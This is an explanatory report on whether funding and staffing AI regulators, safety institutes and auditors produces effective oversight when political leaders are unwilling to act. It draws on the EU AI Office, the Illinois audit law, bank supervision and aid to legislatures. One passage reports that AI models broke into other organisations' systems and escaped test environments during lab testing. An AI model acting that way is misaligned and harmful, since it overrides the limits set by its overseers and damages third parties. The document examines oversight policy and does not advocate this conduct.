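# Whether funding and staffing AI regulators and safety institutes produces effective oversight when political will is missing

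## AI oversight bodies and what they need in order to act

AI oversight means finding out what AI developers and users do, judging it against a standard, and making them change it where it falls short. Governments have funded bodies to do this since about 2023, when the United Kingdom and the United States each founded an institute to test AI models. The European Union passed a broad law, the AI Act, in 2024, and an EU office has had the power to enforce part of it since August 2026. Several US states have their own AI laws.

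An AI oversight body can spend its funding on staff, computers and expert advice, but the decision to fine a large company usually rests with a minister, a commissioner or an attorney general, who has other concerns to weigh. Specialists in government reform still disagree about whether the funding achieves anything when these officials would rather not act, a question that long predates AI.

### Regulators, safety institutes and auditors

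A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information, give orders or impose penalties. The clearest example in AI is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It supervises companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which people can use for many different tasks. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists powers that range from demanding documents to pulling a model off the European market. The top fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, that would exceed €9 billion.

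A safety institute tests AI models and gives advice, but it usually cannot give orders. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, describes itself as a research organisation that informs governments about the risks of advanced AI. AISI can tell a developer that a safeguard fails, but it cannot make the developer fix it. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, is the same kind of body.

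An auditor is an outside organisation, often private, that checks a company's claims against evidence. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the first American state law to require such audits. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, and it applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. From January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the act and explains each deviation. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

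Independent auditing of AI developers hardly exists as a profession yet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information", and finds that even the best current assessments lack features that are standard in more established industries. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit called AVERI to press for such audits. He objects that AI companies currently check their own work, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

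### The oversight chain

Whatever its legal form, an oversight body must get information, judge it, order changes, punish refusal, and check that the changes were made. Several bodies can share these steps, but if any step fails, AI companies can carry on as before.

| Link | What money and staff can supply | What someone in power must decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Get information | People who know what to ask for; secure computers and testing tools | To give the body a legal right to answers, and to insist when a company stalls |
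| Judge it | Expertise, test methods, time | What the standard is and which conduct it covers |
| Order a change | A case file that will survive an appeal | To issue the order |
| Punish refusal | Lawyers | To fine, sue or ban, and to put up with the consequences |
| Check that the change happened | Repeat tests and inspections | To reopen the case if nothing has changed |

The EU's law follows this order quite closely. As Christoph explains, Article 91 of the AI Act lets the AI Office demand documents. If the documents are insufficient or an expert panel raises an alert, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model directly, with access to source code if needed. Article 93 covers orders, and Article 101 covers fines, including a lower tier of 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million for companies that ignore a request or refuse access. To check on a promised change, the office would presumably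 use its information and evaluation powers again.

Judging seems to be the part of oversight that money alone comes closest to providing, but even there money has limits. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. The EU is investigating, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape a test environment. Four members of the European Parliament say that the rules do not cover the research, testing or development phase. A Commission spokesman, in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, says that they do, provided the loss of control affects the EU's internal market. More testers could establish exactly what the models did, but courts and legislators would still have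 to settle what the law covers.

An oversight body's access to information can also depend on another government's decision. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after the US government issued export control orders. An EU official acknowledged that this could happen again, in a report carried by The New Indian Express.

Political will matters most at the two middle steps, ordering a change and punishing refusal. A skilled team can draft an order in a few weeks, but somebody with authority has to issue it. In the EU, the Commission as a whole holds the power to fine, and it has left itself plenty of discretion. It calls "technical compliance dialogues" with companies its first tool of choice and says the AI Office "may" use its formal powers where those talks are not sufficient. Someone still has to judge when talks are no longer sufficient, and more funding cannot replace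 that judgement.

Illinois divides the chain differently. The auditor gathers and judges, and the next year's audit serves as the check. The state agency can charge the large developers fees to cover its costs, so its funding is fairly secure. But only the attorney general can sue, and the official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* page confirms that private citizens cannot. A damning audit therefore leads to a penalty only if one elected official chooses to seek it. The penalty is capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Three million dollars is 0.6 percent of revenue for the smallest company the law covers, and much less for the biggest.

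### Capacity and political will

Capacity means the staff, money, skills, tools and access to information that allow a body to do its work. Most of it can be counted. Political will means the readiness of those who control a body to let it enforce and to accept the consequences. Their actions are better evidence of it than their statements. Enforcement means the orders, fines, bans or prosecutions that result from a finding, and the compliance they produce.

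The definition of political will draws mainly on *Unpacking the concept of political will to confront corruption* (2010), which the development scholar Derick Brinkerhoff wrote for U4, an anti-corruption resource centre. He defines will as a commitment to act towards a set of objectives and to keep making the sacrifices this requires over time. Speeches, new laws and treaty signatures alone are weak evidence of will. He also stresses that will comes in degrees and can be negative, as when an official works to undermine a reform.

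By that standard, the Illinois vote is encouraging but not conclusive. The state's House passed the audit bill 110 to 0, its Senate passed it 52 to 5, and the governor signed it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. But the politically harder step, a lawsuit against a company that fails its audit, cannot come before 2028.

Not everyone separates political will from capacity. In *Defining Political Will*, Post, Raile and Raile (2010) define will as the extent of committed support among key decision makers for a particular solution to a particular problem, and they count capacity as part of it. They have a good reason, since otherwise a government could get credit for will by announcing a policy it had no means of carrying out. But a funder most needs to know whether money can buy what is missing, and the merged definition hides this.

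They also distinguish between those who have to agree before anything happens and those who only have to refrain from blocking it, which is useful under either definition. For an AI regulator, these groups might include the head of the agency, the minister above it, the finance ministry and the legislature. If the minister can overrule the agency head, the head's will to act counts for little.

### Why leaders may not want enforcement

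A leader can believe that AI is dangerous and still have reasons to leave the companies alone. The reason politicians mention most freely is rivalry between countries. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes leaders around the world weighing control of the technology against market leadership. It describes the EU as wanting protection from AI while trying to catch up with the United States and China from a distant third place. A government in that position may fear that every strict order slows its own industry more than its rivals'.

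Investment can also make governments reluctant to enforce AI rules, because the companies that build data centres are often the ones a regulator would have to fine. According to AP, the EU announced 38 extra staff for the AI Office in the same week as record investment in AI infrastructure inside the bloc. Tax revenue presumably matters too, since a government that hopes to tax AI profits has some reason to want them made at home.

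Regulators also face the threat of retaliation from abroad, for which the evidence is unusually direct. On July 23, 2026, the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. AFP's *Trump says EU to pay ‘very big price’ for Google fine* reports that the next day President Trump threatened a "substantial tariff" and a trade investigation. It is unclear how seriously to take this. Mason's *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine* notes that Trump has often threatened America's largest trading partners with tariffs, carrying out some threats and retreating from others. The Commission had also imposed the fine despite his earlier warnings. Even so, in the AFP report that The New Indian Express carried, an EU official admitted that the bloc may think twice before using its full powers over AI on American firms, because Europe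 depends on American technology. This is one person's view, given anonymously, but it is close to a plain statement that the obstacle is political will.

Ties to industry weaken oversight less visibly. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement much like the one in Illinois, but it was dropped from the law during months of negotiations that NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) describes as heavily influenced by industry. The mechanism is familiar from other fields. *Understanding change as politics not political will* (Pedley, 2024), a research note for the UK government, cites a study of property tax reform in Sierra Leone. The reform promised benefits to a large, scattered public and threatened a few powerful, organised people. In the city of Makeni, collection stalled because the council would not confront them, while in Bo the mayor led the effort in person and the council used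 weekly radio discussions to show residents where the money went. AI rules similarly threaten a handful of very rich companies and promise benefits to almost everyone else.

Timing makes the problem worse, because the burdens of enforcement are immediate, while the benefit is often a disaster that does not happen, perhaps years later and under another government. Pedley describes a similar case in a district in Ghana, where the chief executive was competing for his party's parliamentary nomination. He judged that new classroom blocks would serve his ambitions better than "invisible" work on accountability, and teacher absence went largely unaddressed. Preventing an AI catastrophe is also nearly invisible to voters, though the break-ins of July 2026 may have changed this a little by giving them something to see.

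### Three views of what should come first

One school says to build capacity first, because regulators cannot enforce rules if they cannot detect violations. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that governments will regulate AI effectively only if they understand it better than they do now, and that only governments can run some tests because they involve national security. Expertise also takes years to assemble, and a leader who becomes willing to act after an accident will need people who already know how the models work. The argument does not explain why a government that understands a problem would then act on it.

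A second school focuses on incentives and holds that unused capacity changes nothing. In its work on corruption, USAID, the US government's aid agency, summarizes practitioners' reports that unwilling politicians block reforms, delay them, deny them resources or create rules that work against them. If that is right, capacity without will is also unstable, because the people who control the budget can take it away. Companies also learn from inaction, and Christoph warns that if the AI Office's first dialogues end in vague assurances, AI providers will draw conclusions about how willing it is to confront them. However, USAID is wary of blaming a lack of political will, because will is so hard to measure that its absence can be used to explain any failure after the fact.

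The third view is that political will and capacity build each other. Pedley presents researcher Carmen Malena's scheme, in which will has three mutually reinforcing parts: leaders must want to act, be confident that they can, and face enough pressure that inaction would hurt them. Brinkerhoff's paper for U4 adds a reason to think that capacity strengthens will. Leaders who doubt that they have the means to succeed often prefer not to try, and their caution looks like indifference to outsiders. If this is right, a few good engineers could make a timid regulator bold. The weakness is that the theory fits almost any outcome unless its supporters specify how long the process takes and what conditions it needs. The process can also run in reverse, with idle staff leaving and the next leader having even less to work with.

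Much of the disagreement is about what happens to an oversight body's findings when the people above it are unwilling to act. The incentives school is probably right if the findings go only to a minister who does not want them. But if they also reach courts, legislators, journalists or a regulator in another country, paying for them may be worthwhile even when political will is missing.

By the end of this report, funders should be able to decide whether to fund an oversight body under reluctant leaders, which parts of the oversight process to pay for, and what legal conditions to ask for first. People assessing an existing body should be able to tell whether it is inactive because it lacks staff or because someone wants it to be. AI oversight is too new for its own record to settle these questions, so much of the evidence comes from developing states, where donors have funded parliaments,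 inspectors and anti-corruption agencies for decades.

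## How to tell a shortage of capacity from a shortage of will

A regulator that fines nobody may have too few investigators, or its minister may want the companies left alone. These cases look much the same from outside, and officials have reasons to obscure the difference. A minister would rather blame a lack of funds than admit to protecting an industry, and an agency head who is asking for money gains little by admitting that money is not the problem.

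It helps to first estimate what a company stands to lose by breaking the rule, then find where cases stop, identify who caused any shortage, compare how the regulator treats similar companies, and finally check the diagnosis against signs written down in advance.

### Estimate the expected penalty

Since Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s, economists have often treated a would-be rule-breaker as someone who weighs the gain from a breach against the likely penalty. A simple version multiplies four numbers:

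expected penalty = chance of inspection × chance that an inspection detects the breach × chance that detection leads to punishment × fine

Suppose, for illustration, that a company can make 10 million by skipping a safety requirement, and the fine is 100 million. The regulator inspects one company in five, an inspection uncovers the breach half the time, and one uncovered breach in ten leads to a fine. The expected penalty is then 1 million, a tenth of what the company gains from the breach.

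| Situation | Inspection | Detection | Punishment | Expected penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 million |
| Twice as many inspections | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 million |
| Certain punishment | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 million |
| Twice as many inspections and certain punishment | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 20 million |
| Perfect inspection and detection | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 million |

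Money and staff mostly raise the chances of inspection and detection, while the chance of punishment depends mostly on whoever approves the fine. If inspections double, the company still comes out 8 million ahead by breaking the rules. If punishment is certain, it breaks even. With both changes, it can expect to lose money.

The bottom row is probably the most useful for a funder. Even a regulator that inspected every company and missed nothing would only bring the expected penalty up to the gain from the breach. More capacity can't raise the expected penalty above the fine times the chance that a detected breach is punished. If one detected breach in twenty led to a fine, that limit would be 5 million, and the breach would still be profitable however good the inspectors were.

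Legislators can also limit what a regulator can achieve by writing a low cap on penalties into the law. In Illinois, yearly audits will make inspection almost certain, but better auditors cannot raise the state's low cap.

The model wrongly treats the four numbers as independent. Officials drop cases that they expect to lose, so better evidence makes punishment more likely. *Good Supervision* (Adrian, Moretti and colleagues, 2023), a paper by staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), lists the burden of proof and the fear of legal challenge among the reasons bank supervisors hesitate to act. If the extra staff who double inspections also build stronger cases, and the chance of punishment rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the expected penalty becomes 6 million instead of 2 million.

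More inspections can also lower the chance that a finding leads to punishment, because a leader who dislikes the new findings may block more of them. If that chance halves from 0.1 to 0.05, doubling inspections achieves nothing. A favourable effect can't be assumed, since a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that about doubled factory inspections hardly reduced pollution.

The model also leaves out every consequence except the fine. A published finding may worry customers, insurers or investors even if no official acts on it. A safety institute cannot fine anyone, so these may be the only consequences it can impose.

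### Find where cases stop

The next step is to follow actual cases along the oversight chain and see where they stall. Bank supervision is a useful guide because it is much older than AI oversight and has better records. After the 2008 financial crisis, *The Making of Good Supervision* (Elliott, Narain and colleagues, 2010) observed that most countries had worked under broadly the same rules but had supervised their banks differently. It argued that good supervisors need both the ability and the will to act.

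"The Making of Good Supervision: Learning to Say 'No'", an IMF paper on financial supervision, distinguishes a supervisor's ability to act from its will to act. It lists legal authority, resources, a clear strategy, sound internal organisation and good working relations with other agencies under ability. Under will, it lists a clear mandate, operational independence, accountability, skilled staff and a relationship with the industry that avoids capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. Skilled staff also add to ability, but they presumably affect will because an examiner who only half understands a bank's business will not dare to contradict its managers. Civil servants dealing with AI researchers probably often feel the same reluctance.

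The IMF's "will" is narrower than political will because it refers only to the will of the supervisors themselves, not of the people who control them. A timid regulator under a willing minister may become bolder with training, a clearer mandate or legal protection for its staff. Adrian and colleagues reviewed 60 national assessments from 2012 to mid-2023 and found that nearly a fifth of jurisdictions lacked such protection or had serious gaps in it. If the minister is the obstacle, a funder can pay for all of these measures and the regulator might still not fine anyone.

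The American bank failures of March 2023 show why it helps to find the stage at which oversight failed. Silicon Valley Bank, one of the failed banks, lost $42 billion of deposits in a single day. According to the official reviews that Adrian and colleagues summarise, supervisors had already identified several of the relevant weaknesses at the failed banks. But they largely left the banks to decide how to respond, and did not consistently press the matter when the banks ignored their advice. Oversight therefore failed mainly between judging that the banks had problems and ordering them to act. Capacity also fell somewhat short, since a lack of resources had slowed examinations in at least one case.

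Supervisors may hesitate even when no one in power is protecting the banks. They may prefer informal warnings, face a slow procedure, or fear that a public order will start the panic they want to prevent. The IMF also lists political pressure and closeness to the industry as possible reasons. When a finding leads to no action, an assessor therefore knows which stage to look at, but still has to ask the people there why they stopped.

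A lack of findings is harder to interpret. The industry may be behaving well, the inspectors may be too few, or the inspectors may be hiding what they see. *What Anti-Corruption Policy Can Learn from Theories of Sector Regulation* (Estache and Wren-Lewis, 2010) distinguishes two kinds of capture. In the "capture of information", a company gets an auditor or inspector to conceal the facts, so even an honest decision maker never hears of the problem. In the "capture of decisions", the decision maker has the facts, but the company influences how they act. It can do this legally, such as by lobbying or offering the prospect of a job, and it may influence the authorities above the agency instead of the agency itself.

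An assessor can test for the capture of information by having a different team repeat a sample of the inspections. In AI, a second laboratory might rerun some of the tests on the same model. If it finds serious faults that the original testers did not report, those testers were either not good enough or not candid, and giving them more money is unlikely to help unless something else changes. If the second team confirms the original results, the assessor can look for the problem among the people the testers report to.

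### Ask who caused the shortage

Finding a real shortage of staff or money does not settle whether the problem is capacity or will, because a government can deny a regulator resources on purpose. Holland (2015), in *Voting for Forbearance*, a study of why Latin American politicians tolerate lawbreaking, notes that governments can withdraw resources as a strategy for not enforcing the law. Post and colleagues describe how governments around the world create anti-corruption bodies and then deny them the money or powers to fight corruption. Adrian and colleagues add that tight budgets in bank supervision often reflect a lack of independence.

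Budget records can often show who decided to limit a body's funding. The assessor needs to know what the body asked for, who cut the request, and whether similar agencies had similar cuts. A general cut in spending is weak evidence of missing will. The evidence is much stronger if the cut falls on one regulator a few months after it opened a case against a large company, particularly if nobody will explain the cut in writing.

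Some governments really cannot pay, and others cannot keep their promises. Wren-Lewis (2010), in *Regulation of Utilities in Developing Countries*, builds on a survey he wrote with the economist Antonio Estache and names four weaknesses that regulators in poor countries commonly face:

- **Limited capacity:** the regulator lacks the people, skills or money to do its work.
- **Limited accountability:** officials can serve themselves or their friends without answering to the public for it.
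- **Limited commitment:** the government cannot bind itself, or its successors, to what it has promised.
- **Limited fiscal efficiency:** the state struggles to raise money, so it cannot easily pay for what the policy requires.

Mali's water and electricity reform, which began in 2000, had several of these problems at once. On the advice of international experts, the government brought in a private operator, planned to set prices high enough to cover costs, and created an independent regulator to limit politicians' influence. Most people could not afford those prices, so large increases were politically intolerable and the government had to subsidise the company. The subsidies and the gaps in the contract drew politicians into constant negotiation, which undermined the regulator's independence. An attempt to renegotiate in 2005 failed, and the foreign operator left soon afterwards. The trouble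 began because customers could not afford the planned prices, but an observer who saw only the politicians' interference would have blamed a lack of will.

Wren-Lewis's list is useful for AI mainly because it divides political will into accountability and commitment. Where accountability is weak, leaders can spare a favoured company without consequence, so the remedy is to let courts, legislators or the press see the findings. Where commitment is weak, leaders may sincerely intend to enforce the rules but give way when a company threatens to move its investment elsewhere, so they need a way to bind themselves in advance. A rich country cannot easily blame fiscal weakness for a tiny AI institute, although it may fairly say that good engineers will not work for a civil service salary.

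Commitment is also hard to judge from a short record. Wren-Lewis builds a mathematical model of a government that may seize the value of a company's investment after the company has made it. In the model, periods of investment and good behaviour alternate with periods of seizure because the government's character can change. Similarly, two good years from an AI regulator would be encouraging but wouldn't prove much about how it would act in the third year.

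Politicians' behaviour can depend heavily on how a decision reaches them, as an example from Post and colleagues shows. For years, members of the US Congress blocked the closure of surplus military bases in their own districts. In the late 1980s, Congress created a bipartisan commission to draw up a list of bases to close. The president could only accept or reject the whole list, and Congress could only block it as a whole. Closures became possible, although members presumably cared about their districts as much as before.

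### Compare like cases

Holland distinguishes states that cannot enforce a law from those that will not. She defines forbearance as intentional and revocable government leniency towards violations of the law. If the state lacks the capacity to punish an offence, the case is one of weak enforcement. If it has the capacity and those in charge want the law applied, enforcement should follow. If they do not want it applied, the state is forbearing as long as it keeps the right to enforce the law, but has legalised the conduct if it has formally given up that right.

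It is hard to tell directly whether weak enforcement comes from a lack of capacity, so Holland's *The Distributive Politics of Enforcement* looks at where enforcement happens. Holland collected data on police operations against unlicensed street vendors in 89 districts of Lima, Santiago and Bogotá. She measured operations per vendor, because a district with few operations may simply have few vendors. Holding district budgets and other characteristics fixed, she found that poor districts in Lima carried out 78 percent fewer operations per vendor than better-off ones, and poor districts in Santiago 73 percent fewer. Vendors are mostly poor and have the sympathy of many poor voters, so a mayor who clears the streets of a poor district risks losing the next election.

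Holland's choice of cities partly answers the objection that poor districts differ from rich ones in ways that budget figures don't capture. Residents of Lima and Santiago elect their own district mayors, but in Bogotá a single city mayor appoints the district administrators, who need no local votes. Poverty made no difference to enforcement across Bogotá's districts. But citywide mayors whose support came from better-off voters carried out almost five times as many operations as mayors who represented the poor. These mayors governed the same city, so a shortage of capacity is a poor explanation for the difference. The study is observational, but it would be hard to explain all of these results by budgets alone.

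Uneven enforcement can result from a shortage of staff as well as from forbearance, because a sensible regulator with few staff would pursue the worst offenders first. Holland's claim that scant staff or budgets produce a uniform outcome, in which nobody faces enforcement, therefore needs care when applied to AI. A regulator is probably rationing its staff if enforcement follows the size of the harm, but someone is probably choosing whom to spare if it follows votes, friendships or trade negotiations.

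AI regulators supervise too few companies for statistics like Holland's, but smaller comparisons are possible. An assessor can check whether a regulator treated a foreign company and a domestic one the same way for the same breach, or whether the pace of a case changed when a trade dispute began. An assessor can also look at how the same authority enforces other laws. The European Commission's fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act shows that it can pursue a case against a very large company through to a penalty. If its cases under the AI Act stall, the reason cannot be a general inability to fine such companies, though it could still be a shortage of people who understand AI models.

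### Write the signs down beforehand

Any method of telling the two apart has to address USAID's worry that a lack of will can explain any failure after the fact, because a diagnosis that fits every outcome is useless to a funder. The political scientist Linn Hammergren complained in 1998 that political will is "never defined except by its absence". Post et al. and Pedley both quote this line. The Duke Center for International Development's *Corruption and Political Will* adds that people explain success in the same circular way, by saying that will must have been present if a reform works.

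The way out is to define will by conduct that an observer can record before the outcome is known. Brinkerhoff, in his paper for U4, lists seven things to look for:

1. The government itself, and not only a donor, started the effort.
2. It weighed its options and their costs before choosing a policy.
3. It has sought support among legislators, companies and the public.
4. It has committed itself publicly and assigned money.
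5. It applies credible sanctions.
6. It keeps going after the first burst of effort.
7. It tracks results and adjusts.

Sanctions and persistence are probably the most telling signs of political will, but they appear late. A funder deciding whether to back a new AI body will have to rely mostly on the other signs, which are easier to fake. Brinkerhoff also warns against inferring a lack of will from inaction alone. A failure to prosecute may reflect low capacity or a quarrel between institutions, which is why the earlier steps of the diagnosis have to come before any judgment about will.

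Post and colleagues also ask whether the decision makers have the same problem in mind. One minister may support "AI safety" and mean deepfakes, while another means the loss of control over powerful models. Both may be sincere and still lack a shared will to enforce anything in particular. Post and colleagues also describe ways politicians appear to act while avoiding action, such as dismissing a scapegoat or studying an issue "to death". The second is an obvious risk for safety institutes, since a government can always commission more tests.

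These ideas give five signs that an AI oversight body is held back by a lack of will rather than capacity. Each sign also has an innocent explanation, and each is far more informative if the funder and the body have agreed beforehand on what should happen.

| Sign | What to agree or record beforehand | Innocent explanation to rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Findings lead to no action | A deadline for deciding on each serious finding, and who must decide | Weak evidence, or a slow legal procedure |
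| Reports stay unpublished | A publication date, and who may delay it and why | Security risks or trade secrets |
| Posts stay vacant | The number of posts, the pay, and the date for filling them | Pay too low to attract specialists, or slow security checks |
| Budget goes unspent | A spending plan for each quarter | Late release of funds, or slow purchasing rules |
| Cases end after political contact | A log of outside contacts, and written reasons for closing any case | The company fixed the problem |

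Some signs of missing will are stronger than others. Vacant posts are weak evidence by themselves, because AI companies pay far more than governments do. But low pay does not explain the vacancies if the body never advertised the posts, or if a ministry refused to approve offers that candidates had accepted. An unspent budget is slightly stronger evidence, because it shows that the body was not short of money. When reports go unpublished, as some of CAISI's have, a lack of capacity is not the reason if the testers wanted to publish and someone above them refused.

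The strongest sign of a shortage of will is a case that ends shortly after a call from a minister's office. This is also the sign outsiders are least likely to see. A log of contacts with ministers' offices helps only if staff can fill it in without risking their jobs. Even with a perfect log, a single case may be coincidence, so an assessor should look for several that ended the same way.

This scheme depends largely on deadlines. Adrian and colleagues recommend that bank supervisors adopt "ladders of action", under which a stronger measure may become mandatory if a bank has not complied after a fixed period. They propose this to speed up enforcement, but such a ladder also makes inaction visible. Without it, an official can always say that talks with the company are continuing, whereas a ladder sets a date for checking whether the official has moved to the next step.

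A made-up example shows how the record could separate the explanations. A donor pays for 20 testers at an AI regulator. The two agree that the regulator's head will decide on every serious finding within 90 days and give written reasons. Two years later:

- The testers have produced only four serious findings and have a long backlog of untested models. The regulator probably needs more staff, better tools or better access to the companies.
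- They have produced 40 findings, and the head has rejected most of them in writing because the evidence would not survive an appeal. The regulator probably needs lawyers and better test methods.
- They have produced 40 findings that outside experts consider sound, and 35 of them have waited on the head's desk past the deadline without a reason. More testers would only lengthen the queue.

The donor could have written down all three readings before spending anything, so the diagnosis is no longer circular and can turn out to be wrong. If the donor pays for lawyers and the cases become stronger, but the head still signs nothing, weak evidence was not the main obstacle. If the head of a regulator with every sign of political neglect starts issuing orders once the testers arrive, the pessimists were mistaken.

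Governments can learn to satisfy such a list by filling the posts, spending the budget and publishing uncontroversial reports on time. Development scholars call this isomorphic mimicry, which means copying the outward form of a working institution without its function. How a government treats serious findings is harder to fake, so it deserves the most weight.

Knowing that leaders are unwilling does not explain why. Pedley describes how Rwanda's government put great effort into building schools and, after 2008, into switching the language of teaching from French to English. It believed this mattered more than improving the quality of its schools, and so it seemed to lack the will to improve them. The Developmental Leadership Program's *Corruption* (2015) adds that leaders may hold back because they cannot trust others to follow. A minister who would enforce AI rules if neighbouring countries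 did the same needs an agreement with those countries, while one who would refuse even then is protecting something at home. A funder who cannot tell the two apart may spend years on the wrong remedy.

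## Paying to strengthen legislatures

A legislature can overrule a minister who would rather leave companies alone. It can summon officials, cut a ministry's budget, rewrite the law and, in many countries, bring down the government. If outside funding could get legislatures to use these powers more often, a lack of will in one ministry would matter much less. Aid donors have tried this in poorer countries since the late 1980s, with mostly disappointing results.

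### What donors bought

USAID alone funded more than 110 multi-year projects with legislatures in more than 70 countries, according to *Strengthening and Working with Legislatures to Achieve Development Results* (Biddle, 2022), a guide for the agency's staff. The early projects paid for libraries, research services and help with drafting laws. Later ones also trained members and their staff, set up offices to analyse the budget, improved websites and helped committees hold public hearings. This work was never a large part of American aid. Of the almost $3 billion USAID planned to spend on governance and the rule of law in fiscal years 2012 to 2015, less than 5 percent was for parliaments and more than 70 percent was for the executive branch, which parliaments are supposed to check.

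Members of a new parliament often struggle to read a budget, have nobody to research a question for them, and may not know that they have the right to ask it. Donors expected that, with training and researchers, members would find waste, question the minister and get the problem corrected. Greg Power, a consultant who has worked with politicians in countries such as Iraq and Zimbabwe, thinks this approach also suited donors because it kept them out of trouble. In *The Politics of Parliamentary Strengthening*, Power (2011) observes that governments dislike foreigners who interfere in their politics but seldom object to equipment and training. Donors therefore paid to help members get and judge information, and assumed that members would act on it.

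### What the evaluations found

After more than two decades of this work, there was surprisingly little evidence on whether the theory was right. *Impact of parliamentary and party assistance* (Hinds 2013), a review for the research service GSDRC, looked for rigorous evaluations from the previous ten years. It accepted any study with systematic, transparent and empirical methods, a fairly low bar, but found few, and none was an experiment. Evaluators mostly read documents and interviewed people over a short period. They tended to describe what a project had done instead of what it had changed, and some counted conference attendance as an impact.

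Part of the difficulty is unavoidable. A country has only one national legislature, so, as Biddle points out, evaluators have no control group.

A USAID project in Azerbaijan aimed to make parliament more independent and better at overseeing the government. Democracy International's *Evaluation of the Parliamentary Program of Azerbaijan Report* (2011) drew on three weeks of interviews there. According to Hinds, the project had by then produced 125 offices for members' assistants, a database for tracking constituents' requests, a better website, an orientation programme for new members, and two public hearings on disability and social services. Parliament still showed little independence from the executive, and the evaluators found no sign that Azerbaijanis' understanding of parliament or relationship with it had changed.

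They thought the activities were too modest for the project's ambitious goal, and that the political climate and the close involvement of parliament's administration had held the project back. A small project is arguably a poor test of the theory, but a bigger one would have had to work through the same administration.

In 2010 International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, assessed 46 European Commission programmes in African, Caribbean and Pacific states from 2000 to 2009. It found little evidence that they had strengthened parliaments as institutions. In Senegal the finance committee got better working conditions, but parliament's output and oversight hardly improved. The programme's most important benefit there was a side effect. It gave access to skilled Commission officials, who helped to broker a major improvement in the auditing of the national accounts.

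Results were better in Benin and Niger, where the UN Development Programme (UNDP) ran pilot projects. An independent evaluation in 2007 reported that Benin's parliament had handled the 2006 budget better, taken up bills it had previously left unconsidered, and used commissions of inquiry and formal questions to ministers more. In Niger, committees took a larger part in examining bills, and members proposed more amendments and asked many more questions.

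These are real gains in activity. But a count of questions is a process measure (a count of what a body does), so it does not show whether ministers changed anything after answering. Without a comparison group, the evaluators also could not tell how much of the increase was due to the project.

An older survey by UNDP and the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), a worldwide association of parliaments, may explain the uneven results. They sent 48 African parliaments a questionnaire about aid in the 1990s and studied six of them closely. Projects had more success in parliaments that were "reform-minded". This fits the view that money helps those who already want to act, unless the researchers called parliaments reform-minded because the projects there had gone well.

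### Why members leave their powers unused

Members of every parliament use its formal powers less than they could, and Power explains this by their incentives, which he groups into party, personal and institutional ones.

Party leaders usually decide who can stand for election, who joins a committee and who becomes a minister. Ghana's governments used this control very effectively. Between 1996 and 2008, the share of elected members who were also ministers rose from 20 to 43 percent. Under President Kufuor, party managers made members show their ballots, and loyal members could get public works for their districts or a seat on a tender board that raised their pay by more than 30 percent. In 2005, an ally of the president replaced an independent-minded Speaker, and the government cut parliament's budget by about three quarters. A better research service would not have helped members much under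 these conditions.

Personal incentives include a member's ambitions, causes and obligations to voters. In many poorer countries voters expect their member to help with school fees, hospital bills and funerals, and they rarely reward anyone for questioning a minister. A member who needs money for constituents is easier to buy. But a member with a strong personal following can more easily defy the party.

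Institutional incentives come from the way parliament works. Nigeria encouraged committee work with allowances and travel, so members created more committees. The House of Representatives had about 40 after the return to democracy in 1999 and 84 by 2007. A new Speaker promised to cut the number, but after a three-month review there were 12 more. In Indonesia, some members used their committees' substantial powers for extortion, threatening the heads of public and private bodies with hearings unless they paid. Hinds cites a 2007 World Bank Institute review that counted closer scrutiny by Indonesia's budget committee among the successes of its parliamentary aid. Both accounts could be accurate, since members who want bribes also have reasons to do more committee work.

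Kenya is the most hopeful of Power's cases. For years its Speaker, who was loyal to President Moi, frustrated attempts by USAID and other donors to strengthen parliament. Then an election cut the president's majority, and the Speaker had to rely partly on ordinary members to keep his post. In 2000 a group of reformers won a commission that gave parliament control over its own staff and spending, and they later strengthened the committees. Members' interest in setting their own salaries helped a great deal. The reform was expensive, with members earning $157,000 a year by 2008, but it gave parliament an independence that years of foreign help had not produced.

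Power concludes that donors should find out who runs a parliament, what those people want, and which reforms would serve both their interests and better oversight. British committees, for example, resisted a list of core tasks that included checking departments' finances until it came with extra resources. He also warns that equipment and staff can entrench whoever already controls the institution. His argument is persuasive, but it rests on cases he chose, and he admits there are few examples of this more political approach working in parliaments. Incentives, like political will, can also explain almost any result after the fact. A fairer test would be to give tools to some politicians but not others and see whether the effect depended on their incentives.

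### A field experiment in Uganda

The political scientist Pia Raffler ran such a test with Uganda's government. *Does Political Oversight of the Bureaucracy Increase Accountability?* (Raffler 2022) studied 260 local governments, enough for a proper control group. Each government's elected councillors are supposed to oversee the career officials who manage projects such as schools, health centres and roads.

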